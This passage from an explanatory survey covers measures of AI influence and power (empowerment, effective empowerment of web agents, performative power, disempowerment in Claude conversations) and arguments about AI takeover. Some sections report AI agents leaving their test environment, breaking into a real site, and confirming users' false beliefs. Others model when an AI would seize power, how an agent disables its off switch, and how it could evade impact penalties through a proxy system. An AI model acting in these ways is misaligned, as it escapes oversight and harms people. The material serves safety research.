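Heitzig and Potham's measure and empowerment are both in bits, but they measure different things. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect them through a third quantity. Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events, or how much an observer could learn about what the person wanted by watching what happened. The main result is

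B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

B is a minimum that depends on the person's power to attain goals. The directed information runs from the person's actions to the course of events while the person pursues their goals. Empowerment is the maximum of this directed information over everything the person could do, with the robot's policy held fixed.

The argument for the first step imagines an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. If people usually attain their goals, the guess is usually right, so events must reveal a lot about those goals. With N equally likely goals and a chance of error of at most e, where e is no more than (N − 1)/N,

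B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1).

Here h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e, and e = 1 − 2^W/N, where W is the person's power. For example, if there are two goals, ζ is 1, and the person attains either goal 90% of the time, then e is 0.1 and B is 0.53 bits. The remaining steps hold because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, and because empowerment is a maximum over behaviours that include the person's.

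The result covers one person over a fixed period, during which the person has a single goal and everyone can see the full state. The minimum B also requires that no course of events satisfies two goals and that no goal is already satisfied at the start. The calculation uses a model of how the person behaves, so it applies to a real person only as far as the model is accurate.

Under these conditions, a strong ability to attain goals guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but high empowerment does not guarantee the ability to attain goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot blocks all four goals but lets the person flip seven switches unrelated to them, which gives the person 9 bits of empowerment. Another robot freezes the switches and makes all four goals attainable, which gives the person only 3.7 bits, so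 an assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would act like the first robot.

High goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. If a waiter brought peppers to everyone who ordered mushrooms, and vice versa, anyone who knew about the swap could tell what each customer wanted, but no customer would get what they ordered. With two goals and a 90% success rate, a swap like this reduces the success rate to 0 but leaves goal revelation at 0.9 bits.

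Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated situations, in which every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was swapped. The inequalities held every time, with averages of 0.27 bits for B, 0.50 for goal revelation and 0.59 for empowerment. Although these conditions favour agreement, the situation with the most empowerment in a group of 50 also had the most goal revelation only 58% of the time.

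A second minimum allows goals to overlap. It needs only the fraction of periods in which people attain the goal they are pursuing, and the average number of goals that a course of events satisfies, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. If there are four goals, people succeed 90% of the time and events satisfy one goal on average, goal revelation is at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits. If people never attained their goal and events always satisfied one of the other three, the minimum would still be 0.42 bits, because events would reveal one goal they weren't pursuing.

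## Can the influence of real AI systems be measured?

Calculating an agent's empowerment or POWER requires a list of the environment's possible states, a model of how each action changes them, and a way to search all the agent's policies for the best one. For ten lamps, all of this fits on a page. For an AI agent with a web browser, the states include the contents of every site it can open, the possible actions include any text the agent could type, and nobody can write down how the sites will respond.

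Researchers have records of what AI systems have done, but these show only the influence a system has exercised, which may be much less than the influence available to it. For example, if an AI agent knows a password but has never typed it, its record doesn't show what the password would let it do. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 presumably could have done so some time earlier. At best, a record can establish a lower limit on a system's influence, but not an upper limit.

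### Estimating influence from an agent's records

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, work from such records. The agents they study are programs in which a language model reads a description of its situation, chooses an action, reads what happened and continues. They estimate a quantity they call effective empowerment:

effective empowerment = average over visited states s of I(a; s* | s).

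Here a is the agent's next action and s* is the state reached after a random number of steps, with smaller numbers more likely. The formula measures how much information the action gives about s*, beyond what the current state gives.

Effective empowerment weights each action by how often the agent takes it, whereas the original definition uses whichever action probabilities give the highest value. An agent that can turn a lamp on or off but turns it on 99% of the time has 1 bit of empowerment and only 0.08 bits of effective empowerment.

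Even a highly skilled agent would score 0 if it had a single goal and always made the same best move in each situation. Song and colleagues avoid this by giving their agents many different goals, so an agent in the same situation has reason to act differently from one run to the next. The score therefore depends partly on how varied the goals are.

Counting how often each action leads to each later state is a poor way to estimate the formula from text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as different states. Song and colleagues instead convert each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. They then train neural networks to pick out the observation that really came later from among observations taken from other runs. The networks do this once with the current observation alone, and once with the agent's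 action as well. The average difference between the two scores is the estimate of effective empowerment.

For example, suppose an agent turns a lamp on in half its runs and off in the other half. Someone who doesn't know the agent's action gives the lamp's later state a probability of 1/2, while someone who does gives it a probability of 1. The second probability is twice the first, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 1 bit.

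Song and colleagues checked the method on two games small enough for exact counting: a 5 × 5 grid with boxes in the way, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks and three rods, the puzzle has 81 possible arrangements. The method's estimates ranked states in nearly the same order as the exact values, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. On the Tower of Hanoi, after the researchers had the descriptions reworded in many ways, counting was off by about 0.44 bits and the new method by about 0.13 bits.

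In these games, researchers can also compute the maximum possible influence and see how much of it the agents leave unused. As Song and colleagues added boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell further below the maximum. Removing a prompt to reason step by step before acting lowered an agent's score from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on a grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits on the Tower of Hanoi, though the games were the same. This comparison between exercised and available influence would be useful for deployed systems, but it requires the list of states that they lack.

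### Does effective empowerment track ability?

Song and colleagues propose effective empowerment as a way to compare agents' general abilities without writing a test for each one. They adapt a theorem that relates it to J, an agent's average reward over many goals plus a bonus for varied actions:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × J.

The number β measures how strongly the agent favours better actions, and e is about 2.718. An agent with high effective empowerment must therefore do fairly well on average. The theorem assumes that goals are spread evenly over all states, that the agent has some chance of reaching every state, and that rewards far in the future count almost as much as immediate ones. Real websites are unlikely to meet these conditions, so evidence for the measure has to come from tests.

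The main test used WebArena, a set of imitation websites that includes a shop, the shop's administration pages, a site for sharing code and a discussion forum modelled on Reddit. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, which newer models have since overtaken. On three of the four sites, effective empowerment correlated strongly (0.83 to 0.94) with a performance score that gave more credit for finishing sooner. In the shop, the two had no clear relationship.

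These correlations are based on four models per site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. Two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. But the correlations for simpler measures, such as the variety of states an agent visited, were lower, ranging from −0.04 to 0.16.

The forum results show how the measure can go wrong.

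| Model | Forum tasks completed | Effective empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 106 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 106 | 0.42 |
| o3 | 18 of 105 | 0.39 |

GPT-4o's lead over o3 may be partly because it needed fewer steps. But o3 scored about the same as GPT-4o-mini, even though it completed more than three times as many tasks and took slightly fewer steps. Qwen scored about as high as these two despite doing badly on the forum. In 40% of its runs, it left the imitation site for real sites, including Reddit. Song and colleagues consider its score inflated because this browsing was unrelated to the task. An agent leaving its test environment is relevant to safety, but you can't tell from the score alone whether it left or was just browsing busily inside.

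Another test ran three sizes of Qwen model on simulated customer-service tasks. On airline tasks, larger models had higher influence scores and performed better. On retail tasks, where no model completed more than 7%, smaller models had higher influence scores. The smaller models made many invalid requests, and each kind of mistake produced a different error message. The messages depended on what the models did, so the measure counted them as influence.

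A more general problem is that the method uses only the text that the agent receives. Opening another page changes that text completely without changing anything on the website. An agent that could read every page but alter none might therefore score well, much as D would if its sensors registered the positions of its ten disconnected switches. If an agent deleted a file and never looked at the result, the deletion would add little to its score. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure doesn't capture indirect influence over what others believe and decide.

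The measure looks more useful for detecting when an agent gains access to something. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages and hid the username and password elsewhere on the site. GPT-4o found them and logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Although nothing in the method marked logging in as important, typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 bits for invalid ones. (The true value can't be negative, so the minus sign is due to approximation error.)

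GPT-4o-mini never logged in during its 182 runs, so no analysis of its records can show what it would have done as an administrator. A monitor that relies on such records can raise an alarm when an agent uses a password, but it can't detect beforehand that the agent is able to use it.

### Acting in the system's place

One way to learn about influence that a system hasn't exercised is to do what the system could do and see how people respond. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) provide a suitable measure in *Performative Power*. It applies to a firm whose algorithm affects many people, such as a video site that recommends what to watch:

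P = max over f of (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is the group of people under study. For each person u, z(u) is some current fact about them, and z_f(u) is what that fact would be if the firm adopted algorithm f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are. Performative power is therefore the largest average change the firm could cause by changing its algorithm.

Suppose three people watch 0, 1 and 5 hours of political videos a week, and a firm's new algorithm would change this to 2, 1 and 3. The total stays at six hours, but individual viewing changes by 2, 0 and 2 hours, so the firm's performative power is at least the average change of 1.33 hours per person. Testing one algorithm is enough to establish this minimum, though another might cause a larger change.

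This measure, like the measures of deviation, requires a default course, which here is the firm's present algorithm. Influence that the firm already exercises counts only to the extent that the firm could withdraw or redirect it. The investigator also has to choose which people to study, which facts about them to record, and how to measure the distance between those facts. For the same video site, one could study viewers and the hours they watch, or the people who make videos and how they change their work to suit the algorithm. These are different kinds of influence, and the formula gives no way to add them up.

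The measure doesn't require knowing the firm's aims, prices or competitors, although competition affects the result. In a simple model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly can push users up to the point where the service is no longer worth using, and that it has the most power if it can treat each user differently. If two firms offer identical services, each can have a performative power of zero, because users would switch as soon as either made demands on them.

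Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) applied the idea in *An engine not a camera*, which studies how far a search engine can redirect people by rearranging its results. This question was central to a European antitrust case, in which the European Commission alleged in 2017 that Google steered clicks to its own price-comparison service. The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they wrote a Chrome extension that rearranged the results after Google or Bing had sent them. For each search, the extension chose an arrangement at random and displayed it within about 40 milliseconds. More than 80 people used it for their ordinary searches over five months, and it recorded about 57,000 searches.

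On Google, the first result lost 42% of its clicks when researchers swapped it with the second, and more than half when they swapped it with the third. It lost 66% of them when they combined a lower position with advertisements or shopping boxes. The effects on Bing seemed larger, but participants used Bing too rarely for precise estimates.

This design avoids the problem of the chameleon senator. If a search engine only predicted what people wanted, its first result could still get the most clicks, but people would pick that result wherever it appeared, so swapping results wouldn't change their clicks. Since the extension chose the arrangement at random, the arrangement must have caused the lost clicks.

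The percentages are relative to the usual number of clicks, so they don't measure performative power directly. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues define the outcome as whether a user clicks the result the search engine would have put first. If, hypothetically, that normally happens in 40% of searches, a 42% loss lowers the chance by about 17 percentage points, and the search engine's performative power over that outcome is at least about 0.17 out of a possible 1. The true value could be much higher, because Google can do far more than swap two results it has already judged good.

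The minimum applies to the immediate effect on a click. If Google put worse results first for months, people might start to scroll down or use another search engine, and an experiment that treats each search as independent wouldn't show this. A click is also minor compared with a purchase or a vote. But the experiment measures influence that Google may never have chosen to use, which no record of its ordinary conduct could show.

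The same approach would be harder to apply to a chatbot. An outsider can rearrange search results without knowing how the search engine works, but to test how far a chatbot could change people's decisions, experimenters would have to write the alternative answers themselves. A more capable system might find more persuasive answers than they did, so the result would again be a minimum estimate of the chatbot's influence, possibly far below its actual influence.

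### Levels instead of numbers

When an agent's influence is too difficult to measure, an expert can still rate it. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe AI agents by their autonomy, goal complexity, generality and efficacy, meaning their ability to affect their environment. They rate efficacy by combining how much the agent can change its environment with the kind of environment it acts in. In a "mediated" environment, for example, the agent can affect the outside world only through people.

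| Impact | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

They give level 1 to AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, level 2 to ChatGPT-3.5, level 3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control, and level 4 to a Waymo self-driving car.

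In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that empowerment could supply the first half of the rating. They say the original 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues uses a scale from 0 to 1, on which a constrained agent would score below 0.33 and one with comprehensive impact at least 0.67. The 2005 paper has no such scale. It measures empowerment in bits, and its results go up to 4.322, the base-2 logarithm of 20, which is the largest number of readings the agent's sensor was allowed to have.

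Dividing an agent's bits by the largest possible number would produce a scale from 0 to 1, but an agent's category would then depend on how finely its environment is described. A has 3 of the lamp room's 10 bits, or 0.30, and would count as constrained. Describing one of its lamps as a dimmer with 1,000 settings raises its score to 0.63, which is intermediate, although A can do nothing new. The dam's operator would also count as constrained, because 1 bit is a tiny share of any detailed description of the valley.

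The levels don't depend on the footnote, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer them as rough guidance for deciding how much oversight a system needs. Assigning a level still takes a lot of judgement. They give AlphaGo the lowest rating above zero because the rules limit it and it can affect only the outcome of the game. But AlphaGo has almost complete mastery of the game, so someone who treated the game as the whole environment could call its impact comprehensive and raise it to level 3.

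The table also in effect adds two ranks, so it treats every step as equally large. A program with complete control of a simulation gets the same level as a robot with slight control over physical objects. A system that acts through people always ranks one level below a system with the same impact that acts directly. This makes sense if people check what the system tells them, but the distinction is much less reassuring if they have stopped checking, as in Oberman's model of an adviser.

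Neither half of the rating includes the number of people affected. A self-driving car outranks a chatbot even if the car affects a few people at a time and the chatbot talks to millions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention the scale and speed of a system's effects as possible additions. They also point out that the same model can have very different efficacy depending on its tools and where it operates. A rating therefore applies to a particular deployment and has to be revised when the deployment changes.

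### Looking for disempowerment in conversations

One could also start by asking what has happened to people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues did this in the study of Claude that supplied indirect evidence for Oberman's approval bonus. They used 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. They describe someone who wants to protect a forest and asks an AI system to draft a public comment. If the comment misstates the person's position, the person is disempowered to some extent, even though they could have written an accurate comment themselves. Under this definition, someone who relies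 on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars isn't disempowered by losing that skill.

The definition therefore covers only outcomes, whereas Oberman's guaranteed value covers only capacities. A person who always follows a good adviser has a low guaranteed value, but Sharma and colleagues would find no situational disempowerment if that person's beliefs were accurate and their actions matched their values. Someone who is misled once but remains fully able to think independently would count as situationally disempowered in the study, although that person's guaranteed value would barely change.

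Outcomes were hard to observe because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did afterwards. The researchers therefore mostly rated each conversation's potential for disempowerment, for example when an assistant confirmed a delusion or a user handed over many personal decisions. They compare this potential to a patient's position with a doctor, who could abuse the patient's trust but usually doesn't.

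One AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

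The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They expect the true rates to be higher, since people who later regret following advice may never return to say so.

Small classifier errors matter when events are this rare. On a test set, more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. If it wrongly rated just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

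A more serious limitation is that the study has no default course. In the most common pattern of distorted beliefs, users sought confirmation of what they already suspected, Claude gave it, and they built on it. An assistant that agrees with everything resembles the chameleon senator. Some of these users might have become just as convinced without Claude, while others might have dropped the idea if anyone had challenged it. Only a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, such as a randomised trial with a less agreeable assistant, could show how much Claude changed their beliefs.

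Low rates of disempowerment also don't imply little influence, because the study measures a particular kind of harm to users. If Claude persuaded a million people to adopt an accurate belief, none of them would count as disempowered by the study's definition, but Claude would have had a large effect on what people think.

### Counting users

Officials need a quantity they can check, and European law uses reach, the number of people or businesses a system serves. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines face the strictest duties once they average 45 million monthly users in the European Union, about 10% of its population. Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists what the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a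 high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The number of registered end users is another criterion, with no set threshold. The list also includes the model's abilities, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

Reach is much easier to measure than any of the quantities above, but it leaves out how much the system changes what each user does. Suppose one platform has 46 million users and could change the decisions of one in a thousand, while another has 44 million and could change those of one in five. The first could affect 46,000 people and the second 8.8 million, but only the first is above the threshold. In Hardt and colleagues' model of two identical firms, an extreme example, each firm could serve millions of people and still have no performative power over them.

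An AI system can affect more people than it has users. When someone sends a message written by Claude, it also affects the recipient, who may never have used Claude. A system that manages a power grid might have a single registered business user and affect everyone in the country. The number of users is even less informative for an AI agent that acts on other people's computers, because the owners of those computers never signed up to use it.

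## Does more influence mean more danger?

An agent that can't affect anything can't harm anyone, so danger requires some influence. It's less clear whether danger keeps growing as influence increases. The argument that it does is strongest for agents that could control almost everything.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney's orderings leave many pairs of positions unranked, which limits how well they predict what an agent will choose. This problem largely disappears when one of the positions offers absolute power, because no other position offers anything more. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, since slightly limiting what an agent can do only slightly worsens the outcome it can expect. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is most predictable in agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. In a world like the present one, even the most powerful people can't come close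 to that, and pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet life. He thinks that in such a world the general usefulness of power may be little help in predicting what AI agents will do.

The lamp room shows how much risk such an agent might accept. Suppose A could try to take control of all ten lamps, but would lose its three if it failed. If each pattern's value is independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, controlling all ten lamps is worth 0.999 on average, controlling three is worth 0.889, and controlling none is worth 0.5. The attempt is then worthwhile on average if the chance of failure is below 22%. For an agent that already controls nine lamps, the limit is only 0.2%. Tarsney likewise expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it.

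Tarsney gives several reasons why a superhuman agent that wanted power might be catastrophic. Humanity's loss of power could be a catastrophe in itself, the agent could use its power for goals that are terrible for people, or it could harm people to get power. The argument also assumes that designers can't be confident they have trained out the tendency to seek power, and Tarsney isn't sure how hard that will be.

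### When taking power is worth it

Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, breaks an AI system's decision about whether to seize power into several parts. We can turn his account into a rough formula. The system has a reason to try if

p(V − I) − (1 − p)F > S.

Here p is the chance of success, V is how much the system values the power it would get, and I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power. F is how much it dislikes trying and failing, and S is how good its best alternative is.

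Carlsmith's example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. She has a 50% chance of success, and would have to live on the run if she succeeded. Suppose V is 10, I is 3, F is 8 and S is 2. The left side is then −0.5, so she stays honest. If her chance of success were 99%, the left side would be 6.85 and she would steal, even though her character would be the same.

More influence can make an agent more dangerous by raising its chance of taking power successfully, which makes the fear of failure less important. It can also give the agent more ways to take power, so the agent can pick the one it minds least. Carlsmith uses this to explain why older writing on AI risk concentrates on a system with a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one that could take over the world. If takeover would be very easy and could happen in many ways, the system needs only to prefer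 having that power to its best alternative to have a reason to try.

The same formula shows why influence isn't enough to predict harm. If the employee had a 99% chance of success but disliked lying and stealing so much that I = 9, the left side would be 0.91 and she would stay honest. Carlsmith calls shaping what an AI system wants "motivation control" and shaping what it can do "option control". He points out that societies use both to prevent crime, by making crimes hard to get away with and teaching children that crime is wrong. Measuring what an agent can do helps with option control but doesn't reveal its motives.

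Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent system would have a decisive advantage if progress were extremely fast. He doesn't think this is inevitable, because slightly weaker AI systems would already be improving security, monitoring the new system and competing with it. He is less hopeful about avoiding what he calls a global vulnerability condition, in which humanity keeps its power only because AI systems choose not to take it or because people actively restrict what those systems can do. A local vulnerability is less serious. For example, a system might be able to manipulate its own training but have no realistic way to escape or take over.

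A global vulnerability doesn't require any single system to be very powerful. People would probably need other capable AI systems to guard the most capable one, and the guards might cooperate with it. Systems from different companies might also stop obeying people without any agreement between them. As with the ten copies that each control one lamp, measuring each system separately would miss the danger. An analyst would also have to estimate how likely the systems are to go wrong together, and copies of the same model are especially likely to share faults.

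### From a share of resources to a share of the future

People would have less reason to worry about a weak AI system with bad goals if small amounts of influence stayed small. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) examines a claim that would support this, using "stealing" to mean copying. The claim is that for any strategy an unaligned AI system (one with goals people don't share) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a corresponding strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence.

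Suppose unaligned AI systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If every group can copy whatever works for the AI systems, each group should expect to do at least as well as the AI systems do. The AI systems should then expect to end up with only about 1% of the influence over the future.

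Christiano discusses several ways in which the assumption could fail:

- Making AI systems safe may make them less capable, so people's own systems might not be able to carry out the strategies that unaligned ones use.
- Unaligned systems may coordinate better than people, who disagree with each other and have laws and customs to follow.
- People may care less about the distant future. If they devoted only half of their resources to it, the AI systems would have about 2% of the resources competing to shape it instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't keep growing.
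- In the comments below his post, he adds that people might hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Wei Dai, one of the commenters, argues that an AI system that respects its users' wishes may also have to respect their mistakes, such as failing to understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. This puts it at a disadvantage against a system that doesn't answer to anyone. Christiano replies that users could give very broad instructions, such as to acquire influence that they can later use however they want. Wei Dai answers that Christiano's earlier descriptions of safe systems involved much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment. A system that only carries out narrow requests may be safer, but it would probably lose to a competitor that plans for the long term.

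Christiano uses the assumption as a premise for arguments about particular safety schemes and doesn't claim to have shown it is true. If it is false, an AI system's present share of resources could be a poor guide to its future influence. For example, if unaligned systems started with 1% of resources and their resources grew 10% a year relative to people's, they would have half of the total after about 48 years. A system that didn't need food or breathable air could also threaten to make the planet uninhabitable, which no group of people could do without endangering itself.

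### One lamp on a hospital's circuit

A very small share of influence can cause great harm immediately. Suppose lamp 10's circuit also supplies a hospital with 200 patients, and turning the lamp on overloads the circuit and cuts off the hospital's power. Agent E controls only lamp 10, and Agent F controls only lamp 9, which is on its own circuit. The first five rows of the table cover only the lamps.

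| Measure | A | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lamps | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Worlds reachable for certain | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Empowerment in bits | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest total variation distance from the default | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average attainable value | 0.889 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Patients who could lose power | 0 | 200 | 0 |

E and F score the same on all five measures, and A, which can't harm anyone, scores at least as high as E on every one. B's switch now also cuts off the hospital, but B's scores haven't changed.

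If we add the hospital's power supply, which we had left out, as an eleventh variable, E still has only 1 bit and two reachable worlds, because the lamp completely determines whether the hospital has power. E's share of variables rises to 2 of 11, or 18%, which is still below A's 27%. Adding a doorbell powered by the same circuit instead would have raised E's share by the same amount.

We could instead add one variable for each patient. E would then affect 201 of 210 variables, or 96%, and A only 1.4%. That ranking is much more sensible, but 200 decorative lights on the same circuit would have given E the same score. The measure would reflect the danger only because we chose to list patients instead of lights, which is a way of giving patients more weight.

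It may be better to measure the patients' power than E's. A patient on a ventilator can guarantee very little while E controls the lamp, even if E never touches it. Oberman's guaranteed value would capture this, but only by accounting for what the patient values, such as staying alive.

An AI system can also cause a catastrophe by accident, without trying to gain power. One that designs viruses in a laboratory could cause a pandemic by letting a virus escape. Before the accident, it might score lower on a general measure of influence than an advertising system that talks to millions of people.

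### Losing influence without a powerful opponent

People could also lose most of their influence without any single AI system gaining much. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, buy, vote and take part. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for more than a century. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want, which gives people influence that nobody had to design.

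Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could undo this arrangement. Once AI can do most jobs more cheaply than people, firms that keep human workers or insist on close human supervision lose business to firms that don't. People who expect AI to take over a job have less reason to train for it, which makes employers more dependent on AI. As wages fall, workers have less money to spend, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. A state that gets most of its taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

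Each of these changes makes the others harder to stop. A government could try to protect jobs, for example, but firms that profit from replacing workers could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. This can happen even if the AI systems don't seek power or cooperate with each other. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that making each system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

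A measure applied to one system at a time could miss people's loss of influence over an economy, and a measure of people's wealth could also be misleading. Suppose people direct 90% of an economy, and their share falls to 18% while the economy grows tenfold. They then control twice as many resources as before, but have no control over the other 82% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They call it absolute disempowerment when people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

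*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable because AI companies need customers, electricity, factories and governments that can keep order. If AI damaged the economy or the state badly enough, it might stop its own progress, and people would have a chance to recover some influence.

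This objection seems stronger against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment. An economy that can't feed its population may also have trouble building data centres. But relative disempowerment could happen during a boom, when nothing has broken down and most people are getting richer. Preventing it would then depend on people noticing their falling share and acting on it while they still had enough influence.

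### Penalising an agent for its influence

Researchers have considered penalising an AI system's empowerment directly, on the theory that an agent with more control tends to cause larger side effects. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) rejects this because empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions. The paper instead proposes giving the agent extra goals, called auxiliary goals, and penalising it for changing how well it could achieve them.

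Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The designer divides this by Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies it by a chosen number λ and subtracts the result from the agent's ordinary reward. The auxiliary goals can be random. The method includes relative reachability as a special case, but because of the absolute value bars, it also penalises gains in ability, including what an agent gains by disabling its off switch.

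We can work out A's penalty if we ignore delays and assume many auxiliary goals, each of which gives every pattern its own random value. If A permanently breaks lamp 1, its average attainable value falls from 0.889 to 0.8. With λ = 0.67, the default setting in the tests, the penalty is 0.067. If A instead takes control of the other seven lamps, its average rises to 0.999, and the penalty is 0.083. The penalty for taking over the whole room is only slightly larger than the penalty for breaking one lamp, because A can already do quite well at most random goals and even complete control adds little to the average.

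### What the tests found

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In each, the agent could earn a reward but might also cause a side effect. Two of the worlds resemble the earlier tests with the box and the vase. In the other three, the agent could bump into a person, disable its own off switch or stop a pallet from reaching a person.

The reward included nothing about these side effects, and neither did the auxiliary goals, which assigned random values to states. The method still produced cautious agents that did their tasks, even with as few as five random goals. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are closely linked. For example, a box stuck in a corner rules out many possible states of the grid, so it interferes with many random goals.

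The version that learned by trial and error failed the test with the off switch. To see why, suppose the only auxiliary goal gives the agent a reward of 1 for every step it stays on, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, and the penalty is calculated as if it would. Disabling the switch immediately therefore looks almost the same as waiting, and the penalty before scaling is only 1. If disabling the switch were compared with being shut down, the penalty would be 250 at the discount rate used in the tests. The proposed remedy is the kind of prediction that Krakovna and colleagues used for delayed effects, which requires a good model of the environment.

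The penalty can also stop an agent from doing anything useful. In these worlds, reaching the goal square ends the run, and the agent can then no longer achieve any of its auxiliary goals. The penalty for finishing is therefore λ, and the total reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, finishing is worse than doing nothing, so the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent behaves effectively. That is practical in a grid world, where a mistake does no harm, but it would be risky with a system that might do serious damage the first time λ was too low.

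### Ways around a limit

A more capable agent might satisfy the formula and still gain power. If the penalty applies only to what the agent itself can do, the agent could build a second system to act for it while keeping its own measured abilities the same. A company could also split one AI system into several weaker ones. Oberman's cap on reliance has a similar gap, since an adviser can stay under the cap and still do lasting damage over many rounds.

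Like relative reachability, attainable utility preservation depends only on the agent's own abilities. If the auxiliary goals cover only the lamps, E can turn on lamp 10, cut off the hospital and turn the lamp off again with little or no penalty, because it can still produce the same patterns of light. Including the patients in the auxiliary goals would help, but if the goals are random, the patients' survival would count no more than any other variable.

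Turner later explored penalising an agent only for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. This targets power-seeking more directly and doesn't require a list of other goals, but it can leave the worst side effects unpenalised. A system tasked with designing viruses would be penalised for reading a biology textbook that made it better at its job, but not for letting a virus escape, provided the resulting pandemic didn't help it design more viruses. It is also unclear which improvements should count. For example, if a factory manager must not increase production capacity, it is unclear whether repairing a broken machine is allowed.

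Limiting how far an agent can deviate from a default course can also block useful acts. Suppose a fault is about to cut off a hospital's power, and an agent could repair it. The repair would change the outcome from certain failure to continued supply, a total variation distance of 1. Deliberately cutting off a hospital whose power would otherwise have stayed on would also score 1. A limit of 0.5 would prevent both the sabotage and a reliable repair.
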